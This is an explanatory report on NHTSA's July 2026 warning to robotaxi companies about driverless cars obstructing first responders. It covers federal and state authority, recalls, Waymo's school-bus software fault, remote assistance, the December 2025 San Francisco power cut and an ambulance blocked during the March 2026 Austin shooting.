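# The US regulator's July 2026 warning to robotaxi companies about obstructing first responders

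## What NHTSA told robotaxi companies, and what it has power to do

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the companies that develop driverless cars in the United States. NHTSA sets the country's vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. Its letter (NHTSA, 2026) alleged "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews answering an emergency). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called on developers to turn their resources to the problem immediately, and said the agency would schedule meetings with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He set no deadline for completing the fixes. News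 coverage that summer also reported that Waymo, the largest operator, had recalled 3,871 vehicles, but that recall was for a different problem. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

### The cars and their operators

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. NHTSA grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle, which does all the driving within a limited domain, such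 as one part of a city, and nobody has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself on every road and in all conditions, but none is on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran most of the country's driverless rides in mid-2026. In the spring it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten markets, double its ridership a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By mid-July it had driverless operations in 11 cities, with four more coming soon, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. Electrek put its fleet at roughly 3,000 vehicles in July, but that looks too low, since the recall alone covered 3,871 and excluded Waymo cars that could not drive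 on freeways without a human.

Tesla's service was far smaller than Waymo's. When new state rules required operators in Texas to register, Tesla listed 42 vehicles and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026), published on 28 May. In a July shareholder update quoted by EVWire, Tesla said it was offering rides without a safety driver in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Electrek counted only about 21 cars operating without one. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still kept a person behind the wheel.

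Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, carried riders in Las Vegas and San Francisco in a vehicle that drives in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals, Smart Cities Dive reported. Its rides were still free when Morrison wrote the letter. It began charging in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. The letter still applied to Zoox because Morrison addressed it to developers of driverless systems, whether or not they charged a fare.

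It is harder to count the other robotaxi companies. The Congressional Research Service counts 33 companies that have voluntarily described their safety practices to NHTSA since 2017, but that figure does not show how many were carrying passengers in 2026. Waymo is so much larger than the others that it would account for most reported incidents even if every system drove equally well, so raw incident counts cannot be used to rank the companies by how well their systems drive.

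### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driving

In the US, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, NHTSA's binding rules on equipment such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. No agency approves a new car before it goes on sale, but NHTSA checks afterwards by buying vehicles from dealers and testing them. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that self-certification also applies to vehicles with an ADS.

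NHTSA wrote most of these standards for cars with a human driver, and none of them measures how well an ADS drives, so in July 2026 there was no federal standard for how a driverless car should behave around a fire engine. The agency had been working on automated vehicles for years, but of 11 rulemakings that the Congressional Research Service listed in March 2026, it had finished only one, a 2022 rule on protecting occupants in a crash. NHTSA said in its announcement of the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had started developing performance standards for automated vehicles.

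A company can therefore fit an ADS to a car with ordinary controls and run it with no one at the wheel without a federal licence. Zoox needed federal permission for its commercial service because of the shape of its vehicle. A manufacturer whose design cannot meet the standards may apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox's car from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency attached a condition of "enhanced oversight", under which it issues operational authorisations that it may widen as the technology matures. This condition gives NHTSA direct power over where and how Zoox operates, but the agency has no equivalent power over a company whose cars already meet the standards.

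The states otherwise regulate operation on the road. They license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, inspect vehicles and set insurance rules. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some legislation on automated vehicles, and the requirements differ widely. Washington, DC, still required a driver in the car that summer, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, while Texas had hundreds of cars running without one. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law allows a state to have only an identical standard. No federal standard covers the driving itself, so this leaves the states considerable room to set their own rules.

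This division makes a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance an awkward case for NHTSA. When a person obstructs an emergency crew, police and local courts handle the offence, and Morrison reminded developers that such drivers face fines and even jail. NHTSA does not enforce traffic law, and Axios observed that it was not clear how the agency would punish a company for the same conduct. But federal law treats an ADS as motor vehicle equipment, so if the system keeps driving into emergency scenes, NHTSA can ask whether it has a safety defect.

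### From crash report to recall order

NHTSA's most regular source of information is the Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies must report a crash on a public road if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. They have five days to do so if:

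- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed; or
- a vehicle needed towing.

Companies must report less serious crashes, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, by the 15th of the following month.

This order does little about the problem in Morrison's letter because it defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that contributes to a collision between two other road users counts as involved in a crash. But if a robotaxi blocks the exit of a fire station without hitting anything, the company does not have to report it, however long the fire engine waits. Companies do report many minor bumps under the order, and Fortune (2026) noted that human drivers tend not to report such incidents, which complicates comparisons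 between the two. NHTSA states in the order that it will also consider incidents without a crash and may open investigations based on them. It relies on complaints, police and fire departments, the press, and voluntary disclosures by companies to learn of those incidents.

The law also allows the agency to require any person, including a company, to file reports or answer specific questions. The agency issued its Standing General Order under this power, but the letter of 8 July did not cite it. A company that fails to answer fully, truthfully and on time risks a daily fine and a lawsuit by the Justice Department.

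Investigators at NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screen complaints and other data, and no fixed number of complaints triggers a case. If they see a possible pattern, they open a formal defect investigation, usually starting with a preliminary evaluation, and send the manufacturer an information request. Older NHTSA slides list a six-week deadline for the reply. The investigators then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, unless it ends in a recall. An engineering analysis is a detailed technical study of the suspected defect and includes more questions for the manufacturer.

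NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A case that took the full time for both would last more than two years, during which a robotaxi company may replace its software many times. In the letter, Morrison asked for answers in about three weeks. When Axios reported on the letter in mid-July, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into interference with first responders, although it was investigating Waymo over other matters, including cars that had passed stopped school buses.

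If the evidence points to a defect and the manufacturer will not act, NHTSA can order a recall. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the agency first makes an initial decision that a safety defect exists, sends the manufacturer the information behind it and publishes a notice. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety, and other interested people can give their views. The agency must take these steps before it can make a final decision and order the company to notify owners and remedy the defect. The company can contest the order in court, but a later section of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA require it to issue a provisional notice to owners in the meantime.

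Companies that breach these duties can be fined. The maximum in force in August 2026 was $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations, according to the eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026). For recall duties, each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so a company reaches the ceiling at about 5,000 vehicles. The owner of a fleet of 3,871 could be fined up to roughly $108 million. These fines apply to breaches of the vehicle safety law, such as failing to report or repair a known defect, and blocking an ambulance is not in itself a listed violation.

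### What makes a recall "voluntary"

NHTSA seldom has to order a recall. Most recalls begin when a manufacturer decides for itself that its product has a defect, and the vast majority involve the agency little or not at all, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. These recalls are usually called "voluntary", the word Fox News used for Waymo's construction-zone recall in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026).

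The word is accurate only in that no one has ordered the recall. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA and provide a free remedy. It has five working days from that decision to file a Part 573 report, named after the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). The report describes the defect and the risk, identifies the vehicles, gives a chronology of how the company reached its conclusion, and explains the remedy. NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's filing in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), writing that the company would conduct the recall "pursuant to Federal law".

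The company does have some control over when the five days begin, because they run from when it determines that the defect is a safety defect, not from the first incident. But it cannot put off that decision indefinitely without risk. NHTSA has reached consent orders, a form of settlement, with the airbag maker Takata for failing to report a defect in time and with Hyundai and Kia for late recalls. Pressure from the agency can also speed up the decision. According to the car-buying guide Edmunds, many recalls labeled "voluntary" followed an NHTSA investigation.

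A recall works differently when the manufacturer owns every vehicle. For an ordinary car, the maker writes to owners, dealers do the repair, and some owners never bring the car in. Waymo told NHTSA that it owned all the affected vehicles and so had no owners or dealers to notify. It sent out new software from 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The 2015 edition of the regulations applies to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", which describes a customer's car better than one its maker still runs every day. Waymo has still filed its reports under the regulations.

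A robotaxi recall does not have to bring any cars into a workshop, and it does not by itself take them off the road. Waymo chose to restrict freeway driving while it was still working on its remedy. In a recall, the company must publicly disclose the fault and its remedy, and send NHTSA progress reports quarterly for two years and then annually for three. If the agency doubts that new software has fixed the problem, it can open an investigation of the recall, called a recall query, which it aims to complete within eight months.

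## How robotaxis were built to give way to emergency vehicles, and where that failed, 2023 to 2025

A human driver who meets a fire engine notices the siren or lights, judges where the engine is heading, and pulls over or stops. If the driver gets it wrong, a firefighter can wave or shout. A robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) must use sensors and software to detect the emergency and choose a manoeuvre. When it cannot choose, it depends on company staff who may be in another state or country. Robotaxis failed at each of these stages between 2023 and 2025.

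### Detecting sirens, lights and emergency scenes

In 2017, Waymo was using microphones to detect emergency vehicles, with an audio system designed in-house that estimated where a siren was coming from (Waymo, 2017). A car might then pull over for an ambulance behind it or yield at a junction to one ahead. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detected the vehicle and its flashing lights. Microphones are most useful in dense streets, where a siren can be heard round a corner that blocks the cameras' view, but they cannot show which lane the vehicle is in.

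Emergency scenes are harder, because there may be no siren. Crews put out cones and flares, string up tape, run hoses across the road and direct traffic by hand. The ADS has to recognise each of these, and an officer's raised palm overrides a green light. Smoke is also a problem, and heavy smoke later figured in a Zoox recall.

Two companies, Waymo and the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, were running driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023. On 7 August that year, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, and other city officials briefed the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that licenses robotaxi passenger services. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) counted about 50 written fire department reports of interference with crews so far that year. Cars had blocked crews on their way to an emergency, obstructed fire stations,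 driven into scenes where crews were working, and hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment.

The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began. Officials thought this was a fraction of the total, because neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. The figures show the kinds of failure crews met, but not how common they were per trip or mile. The officials reminded the commission that a human driver in California who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle pays a $490 fine and gets a point on their licence. State law also forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway or driving over a fire hose.

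Nicholson and colleagues argued against letting the two companies expand at their own discretion. Three days later the commission allowed both to operate throughout the city at all hours. A week later, on the night of 17 August, a fire truck on its way to a call struck a Cruise car that had entered a junction on a green light. The car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe. Police said the truck's siren and red lights were on (Fortune, 2023).

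In a statement quoted in KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, Cruise's San Francisco manager, Greg Dieterich, said buildings hid the side street until the car was very close to the junction. By his account, the car registered the siren as soon as the sound stood out from background noise, and identified the truck almost as soon as it came into view. But the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which made its path hard for the software to predict. The car braked too late to avoid the collision.

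By Cruise's account, the sensors worked but the car had too little time to avoid the crash. Cruise had an interest in presenting the crash that way, but the explanation is plausible. An ADS has to detect a siren, locate the emergency vehicle and allow for the possibility that it is on the wrong side of the road, all early enough to act. A careful human driver who hears a siren but cannot tell where it is coming from will often slow down before a junction, even on a green light. Cruise later changed its software so that its cars would do the same. InsideEVs reported that the cars would also recognise different sirens, fire hoses and caution tape more reliably.

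Dieterich added that Cruise cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of 2023. Compared with about 50 written reports, that figure suggests most encounters passed without trouble, although Cruise chose what to count as an encounter and fire crews do not write up every problem. While it investigated, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

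Flashing lights can make an emergency vehicle harder for a camera-based system to detect. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) fitted a car with blue and red emergency lights and filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran the footage through four widely used object detectors. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a driving system ignores anything that scores below a set threshold. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame without the lights and at 0.03 in a frame with them.

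In a test by Feldman and colleagues, a blue light flashed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' scores rose and fell at the same rate. Each flash threw glare across the image and changed the colours of the car. The effect was worst in the dark. Driver-assistance systems often add software that follows objects from one frame to the next, but the three trackers that the team tried did not fill in the gaps in detection.

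These results do not apply directly to robotaxis. The team tested driver-assistance cameras and publicly available detectors, and had no access to the software in Tesla's cars. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, so they can detect a parked fire engine as a solid object even when glare spoils the camera image. The finding matters more for a system that relies mainly on cameras, as Tesla's does. When Feldman and colleagues sent their results to NHTSA, the agency replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

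### Stopping or getting out of the way

Once an ADS has detected an emergency vehicle, it may need to stop, pull over, reverse or drive on. A car that stops in a narrow street can trap the ambulance behind it, while one that moves off too soon can drive into an emergency scene or away from a police officer. Police once pulled over a Cruise car for driving at night without headlights, and it drove away from them. According to Gizmodo, the car did not recognize that it had to stay put while the officer contacted Cruise's support staff. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported both cars that had stopped in the way and cars that had kept going.

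Waymo's December 2025 recall shows how a robotaxi's duty to stop can conflict with its duty not to hold up other vehicles. The recall concerned school buses, but the fault was in software that decides whether a car is holding up another vehicle, a judgement the car also has to make when an ambulance comes up behind it. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the signals. Waymo had also programmed its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses.

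The two instructions began to clash in this way when Waymo changed how its ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. The software release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that a car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus, but while it was yielding, the software would sometimes calculate that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

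The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Every affected car had the fix by 17 November, before Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall.

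NHTSA had already opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a media report. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then steered round the front of the bus, close to pupils who were getting off, and drove away down the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before. The 12 citations are best read as a minimum, since a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it.

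Waymo's remedy was to rank the two duties, so that the ADS no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. A fixed ranking works here because only one action is legally correct. It would not work for emergency vehicles, because the right action depends on the situation. When an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi in heavy traffic, the car may have to edge forward or aside to let it through. When a firefighter is standing in the road with a hand raised, the car has to stay where it is, even if a fire engine is waiting behind it. Unless the software gets better at telling such situations apart, making cars readier to stop will leave more of them in front of ambulances, and making them readier to move will send more of them into emergency scenes.

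A later incident in Austin had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a query to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board, which investigates transport accidents, stresses that these findings are preliminary. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The automated driving system had correctly stopped and requested help, but the agent gave the wrong answer.

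### Asking a person for help

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes what San Francisco firefighters do when a robotaxi gets in their way. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot reposition the car remotely, the staff may release control so that a firefighter can move it. Waymo also runs a telephone hotline for first responders, and companies can send roadside crews to collect a car. Each of these steps takes longer than waving at a human driver and occupies someone who has other work to do.

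Much of what is publicly known about the remote part of this system comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he asked seven companies how their remote assistance worked, and they answered between 17 February and 26 March. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, can offer a truck only information or advice, and that the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described much the same arrangement in their replies.

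Waymo's agents work from a shared pool and are not assigned to particular cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, its automated driving system (ADS) sends a question, which goes to a free agent with the right training. The agent might confirm what the car has detected or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the ADS can reject the suggestion. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds" and that the ADS usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. A more senior group, the Event Response Team, works only from the United States and handles collisions, contact with police, and towing.

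In the same letter, Waymo said it had more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each agent on duty. This is only a rough guide, because some cars are always parked or charging, and Waymo declined to give the actual ratio. A ratio like this can work well if cars run into difficulty at different times and each question takes a few seconds, but many cars would have to wait if hundreds needed an answer at once.

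Tesla was the only one of the seven to report that its staff may drive a car remotely on the road. They may do so only as a last resort, can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla said this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. Waymo has a more limited tool for high-speed roads that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

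Markey had also asked about delays on the connection. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds. The companies argued that such delays matter little because nobody steers the cars remotely and the cars can stop safely without help. Motional wrote that if its staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in a "minimum risk condition", usually a controlled stop, and the company may send someone to it.

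This is a good answer to the worry that a slow reply will cause a crash, but not to the concerns of emergency crews. A stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still block an ambulance, and the delay that matters then is the whole time until the car moves. The signal's travel time is a tiny part of that delay. Fire officials had made the same point to the state commission in 2023, when they noted that a fire can double in size in a minute.

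Markey's main complaint was that none of the companies disclosed how often their cars ask for help. Waymo and May Mobility treated the figure as confidential business information, and May Mobility added that companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but not how many interactions there were. On 31 March Markey (2026) wrote to Morrison at NHTSA asking the agency to open an investigation. He accepted that remote assistance was not inherently unsafe and might be an important safeguard, but called the industry "deeply opaque" about its reliance on it.

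### Training for responders, and the TÜV SÜD assessments

Waymo has also trained first responders to deal with its cars. The training covers how the car reacts to lights and sirens, how to contact the company, how to disconnect the power and how to free people from a damaged vehicle. By the commission's meeting in August 2023, the company had trained 2,500 responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments. The San Francisco figure reached 1,765 by November 2024, according to a letter from Waymo (2024) to the county transportation authority.

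The city was not satisfied with this training in 2023. Nicholson and colleagues complained that it did not address the problems crews were having, and that separate courses for each company were a burden. They thought the cars and the remote staff needed better training more than the firefighters did. Both companies had reviewed sample incidents and found errors by their own remote advisers.

In December 2024 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had independently reviewed its First Responder Program. TÜV SÜD found that the programme met AVSC-I-01-2024, a set of best practices for dealing with first responders from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body whose members include Aurora. Waymo had by then trained more than 15,000 responders from over 75 agencies. It said their advice had helped it develop better detection of emergency vehicles and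 sirens, responses to hand signals, and a secure way for responders to take manual control of a car.

In the assessment, TÜV SÜD mainly checked Waymo's procedures against the industry's own guidelines. It also took part in closed-course tests, where it confirmed that the cars could recognise instructions from officers and handle an active accident scene. Gizmodo reported Waymo as saying that its vehicles had been "certified" for detecting emergency vehicles and following responders' directions, which goes further than what Waymo described. A closed-course test can show that a car is capable of obeying a hand signal, but not how reliably thousands of cars will do so on public roads at night, in smoke or among confused drivers. Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of that reliability or of how quickly staff answer the hotline.

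TÜV SÜD carried out two more audits for Waymo in 2025. Waymo (2025) reported in November that one covered how it builds and manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to operate. The other covered remote assistance. Auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres watching training and daily work, and concluded that the company followed the consortium's best practice and that its agents were advising cars, not driving them. In its account to Markey, Waymo did not mention a test of how the team would cope with a sudden surge in requests.

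Meanwhile, training continued to expand. On 18 December 2025, two days before a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association released an online course for first responders, which GHSA (2025) expected to take half an hour or less.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city that Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. But a car sometimes first asks remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and was only then adjusting them to the size of its fleet, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

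The arrangement worked for several hours, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals over the day. But at about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car by hand, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is actually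 the number of stops, which averaged about two per car. Waymo added that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way of traffic.

The hotline for first responders failed at the same time. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers could hardly spare the time, since they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Fire department records identify three occasions on which Waymo cars got in the way:

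- At the substation fire itself, to which crews were sent at 2:18 pm, firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on its way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent robotaxi companies a message at 5:32 pm to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the units on its way there. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

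At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue case, saying that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

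SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its records could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and thought that staff had been too busy to report everything. Most of the reports came in between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not move cars already stuck in junctions. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

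The cars were working as Waymo had designed them to when they stopped and waited for confirmation. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises because a system works as built but cannot handle a situation. Remote assistance depends on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in remote requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline, so crews lost their main route to the company just as more cars were blocking the streets. The remaining option was to move the cars by hand, and firefighters and police often did this.

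Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that Waymo could have foreseen the blackout. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), she said it was "not an edge case" (a rare or extreme situation that a system was not designed or trained for). She pointed out that California loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she argued that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance. The city was concerned about an earthquake, which could start fires and block roads as well as cut the power. Robotaxi fleets will probably be bigger by the time one comes.

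Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, and it can mark a whole area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These measures should help in the next power cut. They are less certain to help if something else confuses many cars at once, because they reduce one type of request without adding people to answer the rest. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they are under strain, will take robotaxis out of service, bring in more staff or shift work between centres. That approach does not require Zoox to predict the cause, though its fleet was much smaller.

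Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that new state rules needed to address. But at a hearing of San Francisco's supervisors on 2 March, Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted that "we did not perform well", KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. The company said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

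Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars, Futurism reported. Waymo's representatives agreed that police and firefighters should not have to do that job. By then a video was circulating from Austin, where a Waymo car had blocked a street that first responders were trying to use to reach a mass shooting.

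## Blocked ambulances and complaints to NHTSA, January to June 2026

### The Austin shooting of 1 March

Early on Sunday 1 March, a man in an SUV pulled up outside Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, and fired a pistol into the crowd. The first emergency calls came in at 1:58 am, and police officers and paramedics were there within 57 seconds. The gunman parked nearby and headed back towards the bar on foot with a rifle, and three officers found him and shot him at 2:03 am, according to Austin Police's *APD Investigates the March 1, 2026, Officer-Involved Shooting* (2026). Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured.

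More ambulances were still on their way. Roger Patterson, a commander at the county ambulance service, Austin-Travis County EMS, told council members in April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street "approximately eight minutes later" and blocked one of the ambulances. The Austin Chronicle appears to count those eight minutes from the first call, which would mean the Waymo blocked the ambulance from about 2:06 am. Police had stopped the gunman by then, but the wounded still needed treatment and transport.

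The car was about a block and a half from the bar, on its way to pick up a rider who had hailed it after the shooting. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn". An ambulance appeared halfway through the turn, and the car yielded. A car that stops while facing along the road usually leaves room for an ambulance to pass, but this one stopped sideways and blocked the street.

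Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) gives timings from a bystander's video of what happened next. People shout at the car to move, and one man suggests getting into it. A police officer arrives about 30 seconds into the video and scans a QR code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo's staff. About 30 seconds later he climbs into the front seat. With Waymo on the line, he takes nearly a minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route.

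Published figures for how long the car was in the way range from one minute to "a few", but they do not all measure the same thing. Besides that Axios story, they appeared in the Texas Tribune, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

| Account | Time given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 25 April | About a minute | The car blocking the street while the ambulance tried to pass |
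| Texas Tribune, from the video | Within a minute and a half | From the officer's arrival until he drove the car away |
| Axios, 4 March | Nearly two minutes | The length of the video |
| Waymo, quoted by Axios | Under three minutes | The entire episode |
| Austin police, quoted by Texas Public Radio | A few minutes | The officer getting the car out of the way |

"About a minute" looks too short, since the officer reached the front seat roughly a minute into the video. The other figures are compatible with each other. The block probably lasted between two and three minutes, because only Waymo's figure covers the time before filming began, and the company should have the car's own records. None of the figures measures the ambulance's delay, which depends on when its crew stopped waiting and how long the detour took.

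The ambulance service's spokesperson, Captain Christa Stedman, confirmed in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* that the car had briefly interfered with access for one ambulance. She said the officer had resolved the problem "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations". The next day the service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said he did not believe the block had affected patient outcomes, because more than 20 of the service's units had responded, the first within a minute.

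That is a convincing reason to think the Nueces Street car did little harm, but it depends on how many other ambulances there were. Most emergency calls do not bring 20 units. If a single ambulance is responding to a cardiac arrest, a three-minute block could be fatal.

### The other cars, and the avoidance zone

Firefighters described a longer obstruction a few blocks away, which drew much less publicity. Minutes after the Nueces Street block, the fire department set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets. Crews then reported four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told council members that firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on southbound while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

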